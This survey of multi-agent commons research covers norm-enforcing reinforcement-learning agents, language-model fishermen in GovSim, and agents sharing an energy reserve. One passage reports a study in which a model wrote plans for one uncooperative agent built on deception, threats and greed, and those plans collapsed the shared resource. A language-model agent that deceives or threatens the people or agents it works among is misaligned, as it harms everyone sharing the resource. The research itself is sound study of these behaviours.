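The first test environment was *Allelopathic Harvest*, in which sixteen agents eat and replant berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster as its share of the total rises. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries, and the other half get double from green. They all do better if the group settles on one colour, but planting takes time away from eating. The second was a version of *Cleanup* with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the agents clean one kind more than the other. Neither environment is a harvesting commons. In both, an idle agent hurts the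 whole group, including itself. Nobody tells the agents how much work is enough, and they are stuck with a poor harvest for the rest of the episode.

The design made enforcement much easier. Agents take the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and turn grey after eating, so an enforcer can recognise a free rider without having watched its behaviour. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts deducts 10 from the target's reward and removes it for another 25 steps.

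Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. With the classifier, the leading berry colour came to fill more than half of the patches on average, and total reward rose in both games even after subtracting losses from punishment. The agents fired about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game. They also became more likely to shoot agents that ate without planting, or that planted a rival colour, than agents that planted the leading colour.

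The researchers then hid the public record, so each classifier learned only from the sanctions its own agent had seen. They tested this only in the cleaning game. Total reward stayed above that of ordinary agents but did not reach the level reached with public sanctions. The researchers suggest that each classifier had far fewer examples to learn from, which made the norm noisier. A central record therefore helps but isn't necessary, at least in a group small enough for its members to meet often.

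The method seems sensitive to how long the classifier is trained. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped its training after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, total reward rose sharply and then fell back, and they couldn't establish why. Perhaps, once a group has eliminated a behaviour, its classifiers get no more examples of it and stop classifying it as forbidden. Or agents may have kept hitting cooperators by accident early on, and the classifiers may have learned this as the norm.

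The method reinforces whatever pattern of punishment happens to emerge early in training, which can be the wrong one. In some runs the agents planted mostly blue berries, though none of them prefers blue to red or green. If early agents plant blue and punish those that don't plant, the classifiers learn to approve of blue, and the group keeps planting it. Half of the agents would get twice as much from each berry if everyone had settled on red, and the other half would if everyone had settled on green.

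Vinitsky and colleagues accept the objection, writing that in some games their agents might develop only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They count this as a strength in a model of human society, since people have plenty of bad norms too. That is a reasonable reply for a social scientist, but it is little help to someone who wants to protect a real shared resource. The risk may well be greater in an orchard, where agents are likely to fire their early shots because they are competing for food. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first pattern their classifiers pick up could be as simple as shooting whoever might compete for a visible berry.

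### Practice on a pointless rule

Vinitsky's agents had to find their own norm. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (January 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead fixed the rules in advance and examined how agents learn to enforce and obey them. They found that a rule with no purpose could help agents learn a useful one.

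The environment contains berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, further berries are worth only 1 point to that agent. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has little chance of working out which one was poisonous. The poison harms only the agent that ate it, and berries are plentiful, so there is no commons dilemma. The situation resembles overuse in that the damage comes long after the act.

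An agent that eats a forbidden berry is marked by a colour change that the other agents can see but it can't. Any agent can fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the agent that fires and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the agent that fired also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The group loses 20 points from a correct punishment and 55 from one that hits an innocent agent. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry, so a correct punishment makes up for the group's loss if it saves the group from eating seven berries at the reduced value.

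Köster and colleagues trained separate populations of twelve agents under three sets of rules, with eight agents playing in each episode. The first set forbade no berries, the second forbade only the poisonous berry, and the third forbade both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Agents under the third set were given no indication of which rule mattered.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of rules they did, and after the initial learning they collected more reward than the agents without rules, even after the reward they gave up for enforcement was subtracted. The populations with the extra, pointless taboo did best for part of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared total reward across 15 populations for each set of rules. The extra taboo led to significantly higher reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth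 periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the first two differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage did not last to the end of training.

The explanation is that chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, while avoiding a berry requires learning its particular colour. A second taboo produces more marked agents early in training, when no agent is good at punishing, so they all get more practice. Agents then punish violations faster and more reliably, which a trial-and-error learner needs in order to connect the penalty with the berry. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

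The researchers tested what individual agents had learned by putting copies of them alone in an empty room with one object and timing how soon they approached it, up to a limit of 30 steps. Agents from populations with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training ate less poison later (a correlation of −0.86). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not significant (p = 0.085). Köster and colleagues point out that those populations all punished a lot and ate little poison, which leaves less variation to correlate. The comparison between one and two taboos is still better evidence for the mechanism than these correlations, because the researchers controlled how many taboos each population had.

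In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) varied the number of players, the number of kinds of berry and the delay before the poison took effect. The benefit of the extra taboo tended to increase with each of these, though not steadily, and was largest with eight players, the standard setting. Some populations with one taboo went back to hitting innocent agents after learning not to, but none with two taboos did.

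The finding suggests that agents that rarely see violations will be bad at dealing with them, and that they may need to practice enforcement on something less valuable than the shared resource. It would be a stretch to recommend pointless rules for a fishery on this basis.

### Paying the punisher

Enforcing a limit is a public goods problem that gets worse as the group grows. In the worked example with eight agents, each shortcut lowers every member's payoff by 0.5. Suppose that punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and prevents one later shortcut. The punisher gains 0.5 from the prevented shortcut but ends up 0.5 worse off overall, while six bystanders each gain 0.5 without punishing anyone. To come out ahead, the punisher would have to prevent more than two shortcuts. In a group of eighty, where each shortcut lowers a member's payoff by only 0.05, the punisher would have to prevent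 more than twenty.

The experiments with punishing agents get around this by rewarding the punisher. An envious agent is penalized less when a rival falls back. Vinitsky's agents receive a bonus for firing when the group would, and Köster's receive 35 points for a correct hit. None of these schemes penalizes an agent for failing to punish. Vinitsky's rule, for example, penalizes an agent for shooting at the wrong target, but an agent that never shoots misses only the bonus.

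Köster and colleagues say they gave their agents an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing, and have not shown that punishment would evolve without it. They conjecture that agents would also learn to punish those who ignore violations, if ignoring a violation got an agent marked. A small tendency to punish what others punish might then be enough to keep the system going, and they cite Vinitsky's agent as a step in that direction. But they did not model punishment of non-punishers. They add that a full evolutionary account would have to show that the benefit to the group isn't outweighed by the advantage individuals gain by not enforcing, a concern close to Hardin's objection to conscience but applied to enforcers.

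An engineer may not mind that the taste for punishing is artificial, because whoever builds the agents can add it. That works if one designer controls enough of the agents. Hughes and colleagues needed only one envious agent in five, but an owner who cares about their own agent's earnings has little reason to supply it. A designer who controls the whole group could instead change the reward for harvesting, as Caftory and colleagues did, and avoid the fines.

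The experiments also differ on whether enforcement is worthwhile. In Vinitsky's and Köster's environments, the group gained overall, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. In *Harvest*, fines took much of what the agents gained from a healthier orchard. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of maintaining a norm is itself a loss and will not be worthwhile in every application.

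Köster's populations without rules suggest what happens when nobody rewards agents for punishing. These agents had the same beam and also lost 20 points each time they hit another agent with it, but they earned nothing for hitting any target. They gave up punishing faster than the agents in any other population.

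## Language-model agents sharing a fishery

The learning agents in the orchard needed hundreds of episodes to find out what happens when apples run short, but a language-model agent can read the growth rule before its first harvest and discuss it with the others. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, to test whether that leads to restraint. Several later studies have reused GovSim, so models from 2024 can be compared with newer ones.

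### The lake and its rules

Five agents play fishermen who share a lake for up to 12 months. In the standard set-up all five are copies of the same model, an arrangement known as self-play. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and all the catches happen at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one unit at a time, at random.
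2. A "mayor", whose lines come from the program, announces what each agent caught. The agents then discuss it in a group chat and note down anything they want to remember.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

Under the instructions, each agent earns 1,000 dollars per ton of fish and has the goal of optimising its income over many months. The instructions don't specify a final month, so agents can't plan to stop cooperating in the last round.

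Piatti and colleagues call the largest sustainable yield the sustainability threshold:

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

Here x is the group's total catch, h(t) is the stock at the start of month t and g is the growth factor. Since the fish double, g is 2 and the threshold is half the stock. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Over a year each agent would catch 120 tons, which Piatti and colleagues treat as the best possible result. (A group that knew which month was the last could do better by emptying the lake in it.)

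Overfishing hurts all five agents, including the one that did it, for the rest of the run. Nobody tells them the threshold for overfishing, although the rules include an example of a safe catch. They learn each other's catches after every harvest. They can complain about overuse or retaliate by catching more, but they can't fine or exclude anyone.

### How a small excess empties the lake

The table gives the stock in tons at the start of each month for three groups that never change their catch.

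| Month | All five take 10 | Four take 10, one takes 11 | All five take 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 38 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When every agent takes 12 tons, the first harvest removes 60 tons and leaves 40, which double to 80. The second leaves 20 tons, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 remain. They average 32 tons each for the year instead of 120.

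Catching one extra ton a month also empties the lake. A steady catch of 51 tons would need a stock of 102 tons, and the lake starts 2 tons short of that. The shortfall doubles each month along with the remaining fish. By the sixth month it is 64 tons, which leaves 38 tons in the lake, less than the month's catch.

The agents can easily repair the damage if they notice it early, whereas a stripped patch in the orchard could not grow back. If each agent took 12 tons in the first month, each can take 6 in the second, which leaves 50 tons, enough to refill the lake.

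Each agent still has a reason to overfish. Suppose one takes 11 tons instead of 10, and the group restores the lake the next month. To do so, the group has to catch 48 tons instead of 50, so each agent gives up 0.4 tons. The overfisher comes out 0.6 tons ahead, while the group loses 1 ton. An agent alone on the lake would gain 1 ton and then lose 2, so it would have no reason to overfish.

### Sheep and a dirty river

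GovSim has two other versions with the same arithmetic. In the pasture version, five shepherds share 100 hectares of grass. Each flock they send out eats one hectare, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution version, five factory owners share a river. Each pallet of widgets pollutes 1 per cent of the water, and the unpolluted part doubles at the end of the month.

The fisherman takes the very thing the others want. The factory owner wants widgets, and the dirty water is a by-product. If all five owners make 10 pallets, half the river stays clean and recovers fully. If one makes 20 while the others make 10, only 40 per cent stays clean, and this doubles to 80. The next month's sustainable total is 40 pallets, so each owner's share falls from 10 to 8. The owner that overproduced made 10 extra pallets and loses 2, and four owners that kept within the limit lose 2 each without having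 made anything extra. (In reality an owner might fit a filter. In GovSim, making fewer widgets is the only way to pollute less.)

### Survival rates since 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. Only five models ever kept a resource going for the full 12 months:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
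| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Most of the other models exhausted the resource in the first month, when the agents have to harvest before they can talk.

GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run and the pasture in none, even though the arithmetic is the same in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only one quantity, the fish, whereas the shepherds have to relate sheep to grass and the factory owners widgets to water.

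In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery three times per model and found that the same models passed and failed as before. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model whose weights are public. Its fishery lasted the full year in every run, and its agents averaged 119.4 of the possible 120 tons. The agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, emptied the lake in the first month by dividing the entire stock equally, at exactly 20 tons each.

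Some small models have since done well at this task. In Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues' *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), groups of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini agents lasted all 12 months with no overuse. Groups of Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, survived in 80 per cent of runs, and the fishery still collapsed after a month with Mistral-7B.

The newest results come from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which uses a variant of GovSim built around self-government. In one of its games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two GPT-5.4 models and two Qwen 3.5 models lasted 12 rounds in every run, while Mistral Small 4 averaged 6.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 10.4 rounds in that game but only 4.6 in another, so a good result under one set of rules may not hold under a different set.

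In 2024, only GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo saved the lake in every run, but some smaller models now do so too. GPT-4o failed only in the pasture and river scenarios, and it is less clear how much newer models have improved there.

### Removing the discussion

Piatti and colleagues took the four models with the highest survival rates and reran them without the group chat. The share of catches above the sustainable limit rose by about 22 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. But the resource lasted only about one month less on average, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.109).

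Overuse can rise without ending a run, because lighter catches by other agents, or in later months, can make up for a heavy one. In the fishery, nearly a third of GPT-4o's catches exceeded the limit without discussion, compared with almost none with it, but the lake lasted 12 months either way. In the river scenario, GPT-4o's runs lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without. Qwen-110B's fishery runs, by contrast, lasted longer without discussion, at 10.2 months instead of 6.6.

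The agents used the discussion mainly to agree on limits. Another model classed 54 per cent of their messages as negotiation, 45 per cent as sharing information or proposing solutions, and 1 per cent as punishment or excuses. A human checker agreed with the model's finer categories 72 per cent of the time. In most conversations the agents settled on a limit at or below the threshold, sometimes well below it. After five agents caught 49 tons in a month, with the lake about to refill, one of them proposed cutting the total to 40 tons.

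Agents that had caught far more than the others tended to avoid the subject rather than argue for a larger share. Talk therefore worked as mild monitoring and disapproval, but there is much stronger evidence for its effect on overuse than for its effect on collapse.

### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

An agent may overfish because it can't work out the sustainable catch, or because it knows the sustainable catch and takes more. To tell these causes apart, Piatti and colleagues gave each model sets of 150 problems outside the simulation, with stocks ranging from 10 to 100 tons. In one set, they asked for the most that each fisherman could catch without shrinking the stock, assuming equal catches. In another, they described the situation and asked only how much the model would catch.

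Piatti and colleagues also added a reminder to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The program updated this amount every month to match each agent's share of the threshold. The researchers call this method universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?"

Four models' results in the fishery show different kinds of failure:

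| Model | Calculated the limit correctly | Chose a sustainable catch | Months without reminder | Months with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku | 9% | 0% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 4% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 1% | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 53% | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Claude-3 Haiku's problem was mostly calculation. It could rarely find the limit, but once it had the number, it preserved the lake in every run. Llama-3-70B always found the limit when asked for it, but almost never used it to decide how much to catch unless prompted to.

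On the pasture, Llama-3-70B did worse. It calculated the limit correctly in 97 per cent of problems and received the reminder, but still stripped the grass in the first month of every run. This is the clearest case here of a model exceeding a limit it could calculate, although the reminder was clumsily worded and may have confused the model.

Agents can also seem restrained because they don't know how much they can safely catch. In the fishery, GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each over the year without the reminder and 117 tons with it, and the fish stock still survived. At least some of their caution without the reminder was therefore unnecessary, which a survival rate alone would not have shown.

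The reminder added an average of 4 months of survival and 29 tons of catch per agent across all the models and versions tested, excluding two cases that already had the maximum survival time. It did little for the weakest models and generally helped less on the pasture and the river than in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues confirmed the effect in the fishery. With the reminder, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini survived 12 months instead of 1, while two Llama-2 models still collapsed after a month.

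Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they can't foresee the long-term effects of greedy behaviour on the group. Models that did better on the separate problems kept the resource going longer. But stronger models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation doesn't show which skill matters. Survival time correlated most strongly with the share of sustainable catches a model chose on its own (R² = 0.92, against 0.76 for calculating the limit), but these two measures capture nearly the same behaviour.

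The reminder also combines two treatments, since it invites the agent to imagine everyone doing the same and gives it the right number. A version that stated the number without mentioning everyone else would show how much the moral question contributes. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, leaves the reminder out of its GovSim runs because the reminder would give agents the reasoning that a coordination method should itself produce.

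### Kantian agents

Economists formalise the universalisation question as a simple Kantian equilibrium, in which each agent takes the action it would want everyone to take. If r(a, …, a) is the payoff to each agent when all choose a, then a* is a simple Kantian equilibrium when r(a*, …, a*) ≥ r(a, …, a) for every available action a. In the earlier example of eight agents and a shortcut, a Kantian agent therefore holds back, while an ordinary payoff-maximiser takes the shortcut because it considers only what it would gain if the others' actions stayed the same.

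In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Samoylenko tested the Kantian rule on language-model agents that share limited computing resources. Some prompts told agents to maximise their payoff, and others expressed the Kantian rule. Samoylenko reports that language models can reproduce Kantian reasoning, with several qualifications, and that this reasoning may be useful where many agents run on the same machines. The results depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes appeared more effective than stronger ones.

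That sensitivity matters for anyone who hopes to secure restraint with a sentence in a prompt. The instruction "Act as you would want everyone to act" doesn't specify who counts as everyone or what counts as the same action. An agent with an urgent job could decide that it wants every agent with an urgent job to take extra computing time. GovSim's reminder avoids this ambiguity by giving a number of tons, but only someone who knows the growth rule can provide that number.

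Another approach is to build the rule into how agents learn. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) does this with reinforcement-learning agents that start with no knowledge of the fishery. After each step, an agent learns only whether all the others chose the same action. If they did, it updates its estimate of how good that action is when everyone takes it. Otherwise it ignores the step, so it never learns what it could gain by overfishing while the others hold back.

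Agents trained this way sustained GovSim's fishery with equal catches in groups of up to 200, while agents trained with the comparison methods did worse. Groups that large need a shared source of randomness so that the agents try the same action at the same time. Without one, five agents choosing at random among 11 possible catches would all pick the same one about once in 14,600 attempts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues say the method suits copies of one AI system, which face the same situation and may run the same code. They acknowledge that it is vulnerable to defection. An agent that always acted differently from the others would prevent them from learning at all, because the agents' actions would never all match.

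The reminder in GovSim has a similar weakness. Suppose four agents follow it and a fifth takes 30 tons every month. In the first month the four take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 30, which leaves 30 of the lake's 100 tons to grow to 60. The limit under the reminder is now 6 tons each, so the four take 24 tons and the fifth takes 30. The remaining 6 tons double to 12, and the lake is empty a month later. The four could have saved the fishery by taking 5 tons each from the start, but agents don't arrive at that number by asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

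### One overuser in a restrained group

Piatti and colleagues tested such a case by adding a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to establish a norm. The newcomer was told that it wanted to make money, did not care whether fish remained in the future and was willing to break rules. Averaged over the three versions, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent and the survival time from 9.3 months to 6.6. The equality score fell from 94 to 72.

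The drop in survival came entirely from the pasture and the river, where no run lasted the year. The lake survived every run. In one run the newcomer took a large catch when it arrived, then, despite its instructions, took less after the others talked to it. The original four had some help from their instructions, which now described them as locals who cared about their village. The experiment therefore tests a norm among agents that were told to care, and the norm still failed in two of the three versions.

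The overuser can also be an agent that has simply misjudged the situation. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3 agents with GPT-4o-mini agents, which tend to start with a catch of about 20 tons:

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

In the first discussion, the DeepSeek-V3 agents pointed out the overfishing and proposed a limit, and the GPT-4o-mini agents then cut their catches. The DeepSeek-V3 agents also took less than their share when the fish stock needed to recover. With two overfishers, one run in three lasted the year, but with three, the first harvest left too few fish for any discussion to prevent a collapse. The outcome also depends on which model does the persuading, since groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average.

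Kulshreshtha and colleagues studied an overuser that is harder to persuade. They made one agent in four uncooperative and gave it a plan for all 12 months. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote five candidate plans, rejected those that broke the rules, and chose the one that scored best on criteria such as personal gain and persuasiveness. It then revised the plan after every month. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour, including open greed, deception, threats and panic buying.

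Averaged over all six, survival fell from 12 months to 6.0 in groups of GPT-5-mini agents, from 12 to 5.2 with GPT-4.1-mini, and from 10 to 3.5 with Llama-3.1-405B. Even the models that had scored perfectly on their own were not robust to one bad member. Greed and grabbing a large share early ended runs fastest. The resource lasted longer under deception, presumably because a deceiver that wants others to trust it can't take everything at once.

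Much of the damage came from careful planning. A single unchecked plan lowered the researchers' index of system health, which combines survival, catches, equality and overuse, to about 51 out of 100, while the full procedure lowered it to 16. An ordinary selfish agent may therefore be less destructive than these results suggest, although a determined adversary could use the same kind of planning.

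A single greedy agent does not necessarily empty the lake. One of the greedy plans called for taking 25 tons a month, and three other agents could have sustained the fishery alongside it by taking 8 tons each. But the greedy agent would then have done best, catching about three times as much as each of the others.

"Punishment", in which one agent threatens to harm the others if they overfish, did the least damage of the six because it starts only after a violation. In one plan, the punisher kept to 8 tons or less until another agent took 15, then took 40 tons every month from then on, whatever the others did. This strategy, called a grim trigger, also ruins the lake for the two agents that did nothing wrong. A later section examines the other options available to agents that can penalize the overuser alone.

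Training, like prompting, can produce an agent that overfishes. In *Social Priors* (2026), 15 groups each had five members, one of which was a model trained under a condition labelled "Antisocial". None of these groups lasted until month 12, whereas all five groups without such a member did.

### Recognising a textbook problem

Shared fisheries and pastures are standard examples in economics courses, and models' training text contains a great deal about them. A model that preserves the lake may have recognised the tragedy of the commons and given the expected response. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to another experiment, in which models appeared to develop shared conventions. It tested whether a model could identify the situation as a coordination game and predict that the group would converge. If a model can do this,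 the observed behaviour could come from the training text rather than from the interaction.

Recognition of the tragedy of the commons can't alone explain the 2024 results. Hardin's own example was a pasture, so models relying on a memorized lesson should have done at least as well with sheep as with fish. Claude-3 Opus did, but GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did far worse with sheep. The tragedy of the commons must have appeared many times in Llama-3-70B's training text, but the model still emptied the lake in a month.

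Curvo and colleagues reworded the problem more thoroughly but kept the mathematical structure of the fishery. In their version, five agents share a house in which trash builds up, and each has to give up time and resources to remove it. Of the 11 models they tried in both versions, 3 lasted the full year in every fishery run and 8 did so in every house run. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake at once, kept the house habitable for all 12 months.

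They suggest that the models may be averse to losses, as people are, or may have learned from their training text that housemates take turns at chores. Some groups did discuss a rota, which never happened in the fishery. Another possible explanation is that the models tend to choose large numbers, which would ruin the lake but clean the house thoroughly, without any concern for the group in either case. Restraint in a commons like the fishery means choosing a small number, whereas contributing to a public good like a clean house means choosing a large one. The trash version is therefore a poor test of restraint, though it is a good demonstration that wording can change the outcome.

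Translating the fishery scenario into Japanese changed the results less. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 and GPT-4o-mini lasted 1. But the translation keeps the story of the lake, so a model could recognise it just as easily.

The objection has become stronger for newer models, which may have trained on GovSim's code, prompts and results, public since 2024. In all three versions of GovSim, five agents share 100 units that double every month, so the sustainable harvest from a full resource is always 10 units per agent. Piatti and colleagues' separate problems varied the stock, which makes them harder to answer from memory, but the simulation always starts at 100 units.

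Changing the growth rate would help show whether agents calculate a sustainable harvest or recall a familiar answer. If the remaining fish grew by half instead of doubling, a full lake could supply only 33 tons a month, or 6 whole tons per agent. Five agents that repeated the familiar answer of 10 tons each would leave 50 tons after the first harvest and 25 after the second. The stock would then grow to 37.5 tons, and the third harvest would empty the lake.

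## A shared energy reserve under scarcity

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, varied how fast a shared resource renews while keeping the agents' needs and instructions fixed. Four copies of one language model share a reserve of electricity, each playing a "prosumer", someone who both produces and consumes power. A run lasts 24 rounds, each with a day and a night, but the agents aren't told how many rounds there will be.

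Every agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of them for flexible uses that it can switch off. It also has its own battery. In each round it chooses four amounts:

- how much of its surplus to store in its own battery
- how much to contribute to the shared reserve, which receives 95 per cent of it
- how much flexible demand to switch off at night, known as curtailment
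- how much to draw from the reserve for whatever its battery can't cover

If the agents request more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request. Expensive electricity from the utility grid covers whatever is still missing. An agent that stores all its surplus and switches nothing off is 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together need 11 kWh from the reserve. (On the first night they need only 1 kWh, because their batteries start with some charge.)

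A drained reserve hurts all four agents, including those that drained it, and the damage lasts for the rest of the run. Heavy use also wears the reserve out slightly, which lowers its capacity. The agents can't communicate, see one another's use or penalise anyone. They aren't explicitly told how much they can safely draw as a group, but they see the expected renewal for the coming day, which is the same amount because drawing exactly that much leaves the reserve where it was.

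### Why renewal peaks at half capacity

With S as the energy in the reserve, K as its capacity and r as the renewal rate, the reserve gains this much each day, apart from contributions:

renewal = rS(1 − S/K)

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes this logistic rule as the standard model in renewable-resource economics. In a fishery, S is the stock of fish that can breed, and the term in brackets shrinks as the water gets crowded. Real batteries don't replenish themselves this way, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the rule because it gives an exact point at which use becomes excessive. They warn against applying their results directly to real power systems.

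The formula is equivalent to (r/K) × S(K − S). S and K − S always add up to K, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so renewal peaks at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take every round without running the stock down. With a capacity of 60 kWh and r at 0.611, renewal is 9.17 kWh when the reserve is half full, but only 6.9 kWh when it holds 15 or 45 kWh.

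The demand-to-renewal ratio is the agents' need from the reserve divided by this peak. The need stays at 11 kWh, and varying r gives peaks of 13.75, 11, 10 and 9.17 kWh, for ratios of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. At a ratio of 0.8, ignoring wear, renewal matches a draw of 11 kWh at two levels of the reserve, about 43 kWh and 17 kWh. Every run starts at 30 kWh, so at this draw the reserve climbs to the higher level and stays there. At a ratio above 1, renewal can't match the full need at any level, so meeting that need every night eventually empties the reserve.

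Scarcity still doesn't force a collapse. At a ratio of 1.2, the agents would have to cut their total draw by 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh each (slightly more as the reserve wears), and each has 3 kWh of flexible demand it could switch off.

### Overuse beyond the peak

The main measure of overuse is the reserve gap. It records how far below half capacity the reserve ends each night, as a fraction of that half-capacity level, and averages the result over the run:

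gap = (1/T) Σ max(0, Mₜ − Sₜ)/Mₜ

Here T is the number of rounds, Sₜ is the reserve at the end of night t and Mₜ is half the capacity at that time. Nights at or above half capacity count as zero. A reserve with a gap can still be stable. For example, a reserve held steady at 20 kWh would have a gap of one-third, but at r = 0.611 it could still supply about 8 kWh every night.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran three models ten times in each of six conditions, 180 runs in all. The table gives the average reserve gaps:

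| Condition | Need / peak renewal (kWh) | Ratio | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 11 / 13.75 | 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Equality | 11 / 11 | 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Scarcity | 11 / 10 | 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| Higher scarcity | 11 / 9.17 | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| Fast renewal | 16.2 / 13.5 | 1.2 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |
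| High reasoning effort | 11 / 9.17 | 1.2 | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |

For every model, all ten runs at a ratio of 1.1 had larger gaps than all ten at 1.0. If the ratio made no difference, a given model's runs would split this way by chance about once in 185,000 times.

At a ratio of 1.2, the average reserve fell below half capacity between rounds 5 and 7. In 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort, the agents eventually emptied the reserve or came within half a kilowatt-hour of doing so. Grok's agents reached that point first, in round 14 on average, followed by Gemini's in round 17 and GPT's in round 20. The agents used at least 93 per cent of the expensive grid electricity in the second half of the run, because they had drawn so heavily on the reserve in the first.

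The last two rows of the table are checks. In the first, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the renewal rate to 0.90 because slow renewal alone might have caused the depletion. They also raised the need to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The gaps grew. In the second, the models spent more effort on reasoning before each decision. This cut Gemini's gap by more than three-quarters, but GPT's and Grok's did not change significantly.

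Grok's results match a simple rule in which each agent stores all its surplus, switches nothing off and draws whatever it still needs. Under this rule, the study's equations give gaps of about 0.36 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2, the same as Grok's to two decimal places. The rule also matches the average amount Grok's agents requested over the first 12 rounds, which was 1.11 times peak renewal.

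The same rule produces no gap at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0. Agents that ignored the reserve would have done equally well in those conditions, so the good results are not evidence of restraint. At a ratio of 1.0, the rule leaves the reserve only just above half capacity after 24 rounds. The reserve is still falling by about 0.3 kWh a round then, because wear has pushed peak renewal below 11 kWh. A longer run might have shown overuse at this ratio too.

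Grok's agents apparently cut their demand once the reserve was gone. Four agents that were each 2.75 kWh short every night would have needed about 110 kWh from the grid over the last ten rounds, but Grok's groups drew an average of 28 kWh from it over the whole run. They must have made up most of the difference by switching off flexible demand. Much smaller cuts from the start would have kept the reserve from running out.

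### A planner and four self-interested optimisers

To find out whether the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks with the same reserve and possible actions. Both score an agent's round as −(f + c/2), where f is the energy it takes from the grid and c is the demand it switches off. A kilowatt-hour taken from the grid therefore lowers the score twice as much as one switched off, and a full reserve is valuable only for the electricity it will supply later.

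The first benchmark is a social planner, which picks one policy for all four agents and maximises their combined score. The second is open access, in which each agent maximises its own score and ignores the harm to the others. A computer search looks for a mix of policies from which no agent can gain much by deviating alone. It stops when the best deviation it finds improves an agent's score by no more than about 5 per cent.

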